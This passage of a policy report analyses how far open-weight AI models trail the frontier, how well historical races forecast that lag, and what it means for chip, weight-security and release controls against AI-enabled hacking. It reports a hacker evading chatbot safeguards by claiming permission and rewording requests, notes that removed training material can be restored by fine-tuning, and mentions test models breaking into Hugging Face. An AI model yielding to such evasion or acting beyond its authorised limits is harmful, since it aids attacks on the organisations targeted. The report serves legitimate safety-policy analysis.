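The two views are therefore compatible. New methods can make the capability gap swing widely in points, while the backward lag stays between a few months and most of a year because followers soon copy each method. The steady view would be wrong if a new method proved hard to copy and the lag kept rising well beyond the usual interval between open releases. The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 may be such a case, because three months later Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on the simulated network.

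### Open against closed and China against America

The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are different measures, though people often treat them as the same. Epoch AI put the Chinese gap at 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven, but that estimate includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones.

The distinction between Chinese models and all open-weight models mattered most before 2025, while Meta was publishing the best open-weight models. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open models made almost no difference to the gap from July 2024 onward, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before then, the Chinese models were notably further behind. This is one reason Epoch's long-run average gap is seven months for China but was only three months for open-weight models from any country.

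The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the two gaps usually move together. They diverge when a Chinese company keeps a strong model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max, which matched Gemini 3 Pro almost two months before any open-weight model did. They would also diverge if an American company released the weights of a leading model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the open-weight lag would immediately roughly double, even if every developer could still build the same models.

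### Decisions to publish

One company's decision to publish its weights can also shorten the lag. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model, and it scored 155.11 in the table Epoch AI published that spring. The first closed models to score that high had come out on 5 February. If Meta had published the weights on launch day, the open-weight lag would have fallen to about two months. Instead, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which came out twelve days later and was five months behind by the same method.

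Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights. The company claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, were also available only as services, although Alibaba released the weights of many smaller Qwen models. A company that sells access to its best model and gives away the others gains users without giving competitors its main product. If Alibaba's claim is right, Qwen4-Max narrows the gap between China and America but doesn't change the gap between open-weight models and the frontier.

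Moonshot has continued to publish its best models after short delays. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before releasing the weights, and that delay is included in the model's 64-day lag on release day. It also tried to make the published model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

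The lag is harder to interpret when a developer filters its training data, because a low hacking score can mean either that the developer could not build the skill or that it chose not to. Only the choice can be reversed with a single decision. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, though that takes more effort than removing its refusals.

Other developers may be considering formal release rules. In early December 2026, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts new models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. Models in the L1 tier could go on sale and have their weights published, under stated conditions. If the document is genuine and other companies adopt similar rules, the gap will partly determine what they publish, and the measured lag will reflect their release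 policies as well as their ability to catch up.

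## How well the past cases predict the gap

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier. A forecaster who knew only how long followers took to copy earlier technologies would have expected a longer lag. How much longer depends on the cases chosen and on whether the forecaster allowed for the speed of AI progress. The calculations below are original to this report and start from the dates in the earlier tables.

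### Predictions in months

In this test, each class of technology predicts that AI will have the median lag of its own members. Every technology counts once, and a lead that no follower has ended counts as a minimum. The error is a ratio:

error = predicted lag ÷ observed lag

Open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, taking the middle of the measured range. Some past cases predict a much longer lag. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, came 49 months after the American one, about eight times the observed lag.

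| Class | Median lag | Error |
|---|---|---|
| State races, second country only | 18–43 months | 3–7 |
| Technologies that are hard to manufacture | 84 months | 14 |
| Ciphers and earlier AI systems | 15–16 months | 2.6 |
| Earlier AI systems only | 6–8 months | 1.0–1.3 |

The range for state races is slightly higher than the 15 to 37 months given earlier because it includes the race to the Moon, which the Soviet Union abandoned. Using four or eight months as the observed lag changes the errors, but the prediction from the manufacturing class would still be at least ten times too long.

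The last row's good result is partly circular, because one of its four cases is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose lag is among those being predicted. At the end of 2022, a forecaster would have had three cases: GPT-3 at 23 months, AlphaFold 2 at about 7 and DALL-E 2 at 4.5. Their median of about seven months was a good forecast of what followed, but it predicted AI lags from earlier AI lags, and from only three of them, the longest about five times the shortest.

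A forecaster can get an equally good answer from the Cold War by keeping only races in which the follower already had its own programme. The lags for the first satellite, the first missile fired from a submerged submarine and the intercontinental missile have a median of four months. There is a sensible argument for this choice, since rival AI companies also work in parallel, but it is easy to make after seeing which lags were short. In 2022, the atomic bomb would have seemed just as reasonable a precedent.

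### Predictions adjusted for pace

Part of the error comes from comparing slow fields with a fast one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for METR, November 2026) estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, an open-weight lag of four to eight months is 1.1 to 2.2 doublings. With a six-month lag, or 1.7 doublings, frontier models can complete tasks about three times as long as open-weight models can.

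To turn a past lag into a prediction for AI, the forecaster multiplies it by the same doubling time:

predicted AI lag = past lag in doublings × 3.6 months

For technologies without a doubling time, the forecaster multiplies the relative lag by the AI leader's development time. Developers rarely disclose how long they took to develop a frontier model, so the last two rows of the table use an assumed value of one year.

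| Past cases | Adjusted lag | Predicted AI lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese 7 nm chips, 2023 | 1.6 doublings | 6 months | 1.0 |
| Soviet semiconductors, 1986 | 4–4.5 doublings | 14–16 months | 2.4–2.7 |
| Four state races | 0.75 of the leader's development time | 9 months | 1.5 |
| Battleships and stealth fighters | 1.0 of the leader's development time | 12 months | 2.0 |

Most of the adjusted predictions are still too long, but none is wrong by more than a factor of 2.7. The unadjusted predictions from state races and manufactured technologies were wrong by factors of 3 to 14. Most of that error therefore seems to come from the speed of the field, as Kokotajlo's correction about leads in ideas and leads in time suggests.

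This success depends on choosing a suitable measure of speed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the computing power a dollar buys in a data-centre chip doubles only every 2.25 years. If that were the relevant pace, the 7 nm case would predict an AI lag of 3.6 years. Task length is the better choice because it measures what models can do, whereas chip prices measure only one input. Still, a forecaster without the AI results would have had less reason to be confident in that choice. The predictions also depend on the assumed development time, and halving it to six months would halve the last two.

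The doubling time is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. With that margin, six months is between 1.5 and 1.9 doublings. The task lengths are much less certain, since one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, that could also affect the doubling time.

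### Predicting the past cases from each other

A forecaster can test a reference class by removing one case at a time and predicting its lag from the median of the rest. If these predictions are poor, a similar failure to predict AI's lag shows little about whether AI is different. For example, the state races other than the atomic bomb have a median lag of 37 months. The atomic bomb's actual lag was 49 months, so the prediction is off by a factor of 1.3, dividing the larger number by the smaller.

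| Class | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 2.5 | 12 (first satellite) |
| Technologies that are hard to manufacture | 1.9 | more than 5 (stealth bomber) |
| Ciphers and earlier AI systems | 4.0 | 23 (differential cryptanalysis) |
| Earlier AI systems only | 1.6 | 3.3 (GPT-3) |

Even when the method predicts past cases from others in the same class, it is usually off by a factor of two to four. The state races predicted AI somewhat badly, but not abnormally so, because they predicted the satellite even less accurately. The class of ciphers and AI systems predicted the open-weight lag better than it predicts most of its own members. Only the manufacturing class clearly failed, missing by a factor of 14 when its usual error is a factor of about two.

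A six-month lag would be shorter than any of the seven in the manufacturing class. But if AI belonged in that class, and the seven cases were a random sample of it, AI would still have a one in eight chance of having the shortest lag. A stronger reason to exclude open-weight models from the class is that copying weights doesn't require a factory.

The median is also uncertain because it comes from only seven races between states that a follower finished. The second-shortest lag among them is 15 months and the second-longest is 60. In random samples of seven, the true median lies between these two values about seven times in eight. Famous races are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

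The choice of milestone adds more. It doubles the lag for OpenAI's o1, quadruples the one for the hydrogen bomb and changes the one for missile submarines from 2 months to 94. (The calculation above used the 94. With the 2, the median error for state races stays at 2.5, and the largest rises to about 18.)

With errors this large, past cases can distinguish a lag of months from a lag of decades, but not four months from twelve. In 2022, they would have justified telling a government that capable, determined followers would probably match a frontier model within a few years, and sooner if AI progress was fast. They were too imprecise to justify a plan that depended on having a full year.

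### Narrowing, steady or widening

The classes also imply different directions for the gap. In the early Cold War the lags shortened, from 49 months for the atomic bomb to 37 for the two-stage hydrogen bomb, 15 for the intercontinental missile and 4 for the satellite. They then became erratic, and the Soviet Union never sent a crew to the Moon. For manufactured technologies the lag grew from 34 months for battleships to 141 for supersonic stealth fighters, which suggests a widening gap. Commercial products suggest a narrowing one, because competitors now enter a market within a few years, when they once took decades.

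Measured in months, the open-weight lag has neither narrowed nor widened consistently. On Raschka's scale, the leading open-weight releases were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind, and other studies disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It is best described as fairly steady, with large swings. So the narrowing seen in commercial products has not continued to zero for open-weight models, and the widening seen in weapons has not appeared.

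However, a lag that stays constant in months spans more doublings as the doubling time shortens. METR earlier estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every seven months. At that pace, frontier models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as models six months behind them can. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks 3.2 times as long.

In September 2026, Mozilla compared the lengths of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It estimated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, and that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Kinniment and colleagues' newer estimate of the doubling time for the best public models is 3.6 months. If closed models improved at that rate, they would slowly pull further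 ahead. Neither forecast deserves much weight, because the two estimates use different data and a two-month difference in one doubling time is enough to reverse the predicted direction.

### Scores that converge and scores that don't

Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap widens or narrows can depend on the metric, even when everyone agrees on the data. They compare a frontier developer, whose training budget triples every year, with a "meek" developer, whose budget never grows. Because both benefit from better chips and methods, the meek developer's effective compute still grows about 3.8-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows about 11.4-fold.

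Suppose that a model trained with effective compute *C* gets a score of *P*(*C*), and that both developers start with *C*₀. The leader's compute grows *b*-fold a year and the follower's *a*-fold, where *b* > *a* > 1. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric meek if

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* increases

for any such growth rates. However much faster the leader's compute grows, the difference in score eventually disappears.

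Every metric with a maximum is meek, because the leader approaches the maximum and the follower does too, later. Given some mild conditions, a metric without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which itself grows extremely slowly. Raising *C* from a million to a trillion adds only 0.7 to log log *C*. Fogelson and colleagues call all other metrics "mighty", because the leader keeps a permanent advantage on them.

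The same skill can often be measured both by a metric with an upper limit and by one without. An AI model's chance of completing a one-hour task can't exceed 100 per cent, but there is no limit to the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. The table shows both metrics for two developers that start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, using the constants in Fogelson and colleagues' paper.

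| Years after GPT-4 | Difference in success on one-hour tasks | Leader's task length ÷ follower's | Follower's backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 percentage points | 3 | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 33 percentage points | 9 | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 7 percentage points | 73 | 3.6 years |
| 12 | 1 percentage point | 620 | 5.4 years |

On one-hour tasks, the gap first widens and then almost vanishes. Measured by the length of task each model can complete, the gap keeps growing, and so does the backward lag. A programmer who checks an AI model's work every hour would eventually have no reason to pay for the frontier model, but one who wanted to hand over a month's work would have more reason to each year. Both patterns have already appeared in chess, where any cheap phone can now beat the world champion but the strongest programs can still improve against each other.

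Accuracy works the same way. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a small gain in score but a tenfold cut in errors, which matters a great deal to someone running a system without supervision. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that even halving the errors takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

The paper's calculation is a poor forecast of the open-weight gap, and the paper does not present it as one. It would put the meek developer about 20 months behind by December 2026, several times the measured lag. Real followers can raise their budgets and train on a leader's outputs. The paper also assumes everyone has access to better methods, so a leader that kept its discoveries secret would delay convergence even on meek metrics.

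A claim that open models are catching up with closed ones is incomplete without the metric used to measure the gap. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly tied GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but the scores would look much the same whether the true lag was two months or twelve.

### Dated forecasts against a simple rule

Several people made forecasts about the gap in 2026 that are specific enough to check. A sensible standard for judging them is the persistence rule, which predicts that the lag will stay at its last measured value. The rule was off by factors of 1.8, 1.4 and 1.5 when each lag was used to predict the next across the four leading releases on Raschka's scale. Those errors are smaller than most of the errors from using the historical classes to predict their own members, though three predictions are very few.

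The persistence rule also beat a trend line. *Prediction* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and extended the line of best fit, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who works for the AI company Doubleword, meant this partly as a joke. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from about 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

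On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 at 368. The trend line was wrong by three months, and the 18-benchmark average by almost two months. The persistence rule was wrong by less than half a month, because the best open model in June, GLM-5.2, had been 3.4 months behind. Some of that accuracy is luck, and Raschka used a different index from the same company.

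Forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview are harder to score. Anthropic restricted the model, which has unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have "Mythos-class models" within six to twelve months.

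| Forecast | What it implied | Evidence by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos, April | Open-weight models match the frontier in bug finding by about October | Possibly met early, on one narrow test |
| Amodei, May | China is 6–12 months behind in hacking | Best Chinese open-weight model 6–7 months behind in October |
| Anthropic, June | Many companies have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027 | Met slightly early in general ability, unsettled in hacking |

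Whether Stamos's forecast was right depends on what counts as finding bugs. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that the security company Semgrep tested models on one common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. On a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and the best Claude model tested scored 37. The result came within about three months of Stamos's forecast. Semgrep warned that this was a single run on one kind of flaw, and the company did not test Mythos Preview. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

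Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports the distinction. On its index of hacking benchmarks, which mostly test how well models exploit flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily checked program curl, and the startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Company spending on the search for flaws may explain much of the surge in discoveries after April.

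A jump like this makes the persistence rule misleading. Suppose a follower stays six months behind the old trend and the leader jumps seven months ahead of it. The follower then needs 13 months, until May 2027, to match the new model. For much of that time its backward lag can remain close to six months, because it is still passing models from before the jump.

The followers may have moved faster than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, above the 76 per cent that the leading American models scored at exploiting browser flaws in July. Kimi K3's almost identical scores on the two tests suggest that they are the same or similar. If so, an open-weight model had reached that level by November, seven months after Mythos Preview. That lag would fit Amodei's range, but it would fit the persistence rule equally well, because the British government's AISI had put the lag in hacking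 at six to ten months for open models released in 2025. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Amodei knew anything beyond the last measurement.

Amodei's estimate held up better than the headlines that followed. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was about three months behind the frontier in general ability and still far behind in hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone, noting that the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena.

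Anthropic's own forecast was slightly too slow for general ability. According to Mantell and Stewart, by October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with it. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 by November, and Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on 1 December. Four companies had therefore caught up by the day before the forecast period began. Because the forecast was for "many" companies rather than a specific number, it is harder to score, and readers may disagree about whether four is enough.

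### What could break any forecast

The persistence rule works while leaders and followers speed up together. The most serious threat to it is that leading companies may use AI to speed up their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

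Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the main estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

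The effect on the lag would appear slowly. In the table's scenario, both sides gain one point a month, with the follower six points behind, until the leader alone doubles its pace.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Capability gap | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 18 points | 9 months | 18 months |
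| 24 | 30 points | 15 months | 30 months |

For the first six months the backward lag doesn't change, because the follower is still working through levels that the leader reached at its old pace. Meanwhile, the time the follower needs to match the leader's newest model doubles.

If the follower also doubles its pace, the backward lag falls to three months instead. Followers can also use AI in their own research, including models they rent from the leaders. In METR's data, Anthropic's faster pace begins in October 2025, so a follower that had not sped up should have been clearly falling behind by late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of about three months suggests that open-weight developers have sped up too, at least in general ability.

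That conclusion relies on public models, and the leaders may be further ahead in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump with Mythos could explain the data from public models alone, and that the steady acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If such secrets give the leaders a large advantage, followers can no longer keep pace using published methods, and they can't distil models they can't access.

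Keeping models private also makes the measured lag too short, and governments can cause the same error by restricting access. In the summer of 2026, the US government briefly suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export control directive, which it lifted after Anthropic added safeguards. A longer suspension would have made the open-weight lag look shorter by holding back the public frontier, even though nobody's research had changed.

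The forecast could also fail if followers stopped publishing their models. If only Chinese developers had stopped, and had left their existing models available, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained the best open-weight model until an American company published a better one. If nobody did, the lag would grow by a month every month, from about three months in December 2026 to about fifteen in December 2027, even if the followers' private models had caught up completely.

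## What the lag means for safety rules built on chokepoints

If open-weight models match closed ones within four to eight months, anyone who wants to keep a dangerous ability in a few hands has only about that long. Many proposals for doing so depend on a chokepoint, a scarce input or point of access that lets the few actors who control it slow everyone else. A safety regime built on chokepoints supervises those actors, such as chipmakers and leading AI developers, because nobody can supervise everyone who might misuse a model.

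### Five places to apply control

The table lists five possible controls. A lag consists of the delay before a follower starts, its development time, and the delay before it publishes.

| Control | Part of the lag it could lengthen | Who has to cooperate | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips | Development time | Countries and companies that make chips or rent out computing power | Restricted developers fall further behind and unrestricted ones don't |
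| Security of weights | Development time, which a thief skips | Every developer of a frontier model | Hired attackers try to steal the weights and fail |
| Release to trusted users only | Development time, and the delay before starting if the model is secret | Every developer with a similar model | Followers take longer to match these models than public ones |
| Checks on who queries a model | Development time, by hindering distillation | Developers, cloud companies and resellers | Followers lag most in the skills that the checks protect |
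| Rules on publishing weights | Delay before publishing | Every developer able to match the frontier | Followers' best models stay closed for longer |

Amazon can buy any chip it can afford, yet its best open-weight model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months in December 2026, so followers can lag for reasons other than a lack of chips. But chips also limit what people can do with a finished model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which models did up to 59 per cent better at simulated attacks when they could process ten times as much text. A country short of chips could download a published model and still run fewer attacks with it than a country with plenty.

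Only a few companies need to cooperate to improve the security of model weights, and they have commercial reasons to do so. But better security would probably not have lengthened the open-weight lag in 2026, because the leading open-weight models were ones their developers chose to publish.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Members could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another big advance in hacking ability. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings like Mythos Preview's using older public models and software to manage them.

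Checking users is difficult because criminals and security professionals ask for the same things. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten violations, and he got past those by rewording his requests.

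Strict checks can also block defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Aspen Digital, safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

Only rules on publishing weights act directly on the last part of the lag. Z.ai adopted a temporary one for GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Özcan and colleagues propose a general version, in which developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The difficulty is that the open-weight lag depends on whoever publishes first:

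lag = the smallest value of (time to match + delay before publishing) among all developers

Suppose three developers match a frontier model after four, five and seven months. If the first two wait six months before publishing, as agreed between them, and the third publishes at once, the lag rises from four months to seven. It would rise to ten if all three waited six months.

### The case for buying time

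Supporters of chokepoints can argue that controls need only delay the spread of a capability, that the lag is that delay, and that defenders can use the time. If all three premises hold, even an imperfect, temporary control is worth having.

The first premise is sound when a danger has a lasting remedy. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, a model that can exploit that flaw no longer threatens them. Other dangers have no such remedy. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warns that fine-tuned open-weight models could run long scams with very little human help. No software update protects people from being deceived, so a delay only postpones that harm.

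The second premise confuses two quantities. Followers would trail the leaders even without controls, because developing a model takes time, so

time bought = lag with controls − lag without controls

Nobody can observe what the lag would be without controls, but the earlier formula for compute gives a rough estimate of how much they add. If controls double a follower's disadvantage, they add ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years to the lag, where *g* is the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute. That is about five months if *g* is 6 and about three if *g* is 12. The true figure could be much lower, since past controls did not reliably lengthen lags.

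Defenders can use the whole lag to prepare, whatever caused it, but how much time they get depends on who they are. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 ended around 28 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, puts the two models in the same class because both can build complete attacks on their own. Glasswing's first members therefore had about 143 days, or 4.7 months, to prepare. IAPS had estimated that Chinese models could reach Mythos Preview's level by November "or sooner", so a defender who planned for November lost more than two months of expected preparation time.

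Most other defenders had less time with a model of that class. Anthropic offered one, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use it. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. An ordinary company therefore had Fable 5 for about two months before attackers could download GLM-5.3, although the company could have used GPT-5.5 since April.

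### How long a fix takes

The third premise holds for a particular flaw only if

time to find and check it + time to fix it + time to install the fix ≤ preparation time

Suppose finding and checking a flaw takes 30 days. Under a common convention described in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the software's developer then has up to 90 days to release a fix before the finder makes the flaw public. For flaws on the US government's list of those attackers already use, the median time to fully resolve one is 43 days, up from 32, according to Aspen Digital.

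Power stations, waterworks and factories often install fixes more slowly. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 industrial organisations in which only 15 per cent installed them at least monthly. In most sectors, organisations did so once a quarter or less. The table compares these times with three preparation periods.

| Preparation time | Developer releases the fix (day 120) | Typical organisation installs it (day 163) | Quarterly installer has it (by day 211) |
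|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 2 days to spare | 41 days late | up to 89 days late |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 (143 days) | 23 days to spare | 20 days late | up to 68 days late |
| 8 months (243 days) | 123 days to spare | 80 days to spare | at least 32 days to spare |

With a lag of eight months, everyone in the example finishes in time. If the lag is four months, even the typical organisation is more than a month late. The result depends heavily on how quickly the developer works, because 90 days is a limit and many developers are faster. If the developer needed only two weeks, the typical organisation would finish on day 87. However, the 43-day figure may be too low, since it applies to flaws that organisations have special reason to fix quickly, and half of all cases take longer.

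The example also follows a single flaw, while Mythos Preview found thousands. Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Aspen Digital reports the results up to 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,587 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

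Maintainers had fixed about 14 per cent of the reported flaws and under 5 per cent of the confirmed ones. If they had started on 7 April and kept the same pace, they would have fixed about 240 flaws by the time Z.ai's delay ended. Fixing all 1,587 would have taken more than two and a half years.

That projection is probably too gloomy, because reported flaws take time to fix and the count stopped after only 45 days. Outsiders can't check the figures, since Anthropic did not publish the data. But several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up, which supports Aspen Digital's conclusion that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck.

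Firefox shows what a well-staffed developer can do. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", but acknowledges that a team might have to put the task ahead of everything else, which a volunteer with a full-time job can't do.

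Glasswing's support went mostly to organisations that were already well equipped. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits, primarily for large technology companies, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IAPS notes that the programme appeared to omit the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens.

Even a thorough clean-up doesn't last, because each stronger model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and defenders have to start again while they are still installing the last set of fixes. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

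### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a security fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Firefox's code is public, so a fix may be visible there before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was given only the information available when each version came out, and it produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

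The computing cost about $1,000 per version, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including preparation and early tests. They spent about as much on Chrome without success. They reported another flaw that the latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

The ability to turn published software fixes into attacks had taken only a few months to spread. In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* had shown that Mythos Preview could do this with some fixes, including fixes for Windows, whose source code is private.

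Once an open-weight model can do this, defenders have days to install a fix instead of months. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them, then ship quickly. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

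### Preventing spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose treating advanced AI somewhat like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track AI chips, developers would guard weights as closely as weapon designs, and models would have built-in safeguards against misuse. The plan mainly targets terrorists and other rogue actors, and relies on deterrence to restrain rival great powers.

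Their case is most persuasive for dangers such as engineered diseases, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and defences take years to build. It is less persuasive for hacking, where attacks are already common and defenders need the same skills. The plan also depends on the rival powers, because a terrorist doesn't need to steal an American model if a Chinese company publishes one nearly as good.

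Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that blocking the spread of an ability gets harder as the cost of building it falls, because governments have to watch more and more people. She proposed using the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen society's defences. The patching example supports her focus on defence, but it also shows that four or five months is too short for many defenders. They need faster repairs or a longer buffer, and a longer buffer may require some of the controls that non-proliferation relies on.

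Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described the economics behind this argument in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and methods let more developers reach a given level of ability, and they let the richest developers reach new levels first. If the cost of a given level falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $300 million to train today will cost about $11 million in three years. By then, a developer with $300 million to spend can build a much better model.

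Pilz and his co-authors concluded that the biggest developers should look for dangerous abilities and share what they find, because those developers will usually encounter them first. The leaders can also use their newer models for defence, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. A better model can help find flaws, but it can't make a hospital take its equipment offline to install a fix. Published weights also speed up the spread of abilities that the paper describes, since people who download a model don't have to pay to train it.

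Lambert doubts that the danger justifies general restrictions. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), he guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $10,000 a day, so many more people could download such a model than use it. He estimated that open models would take 6 to 18 months to catch up and called the delay "a total blessing". GLM-5.3 has weakened both points, because it arrived in less than five months and its attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in computing.

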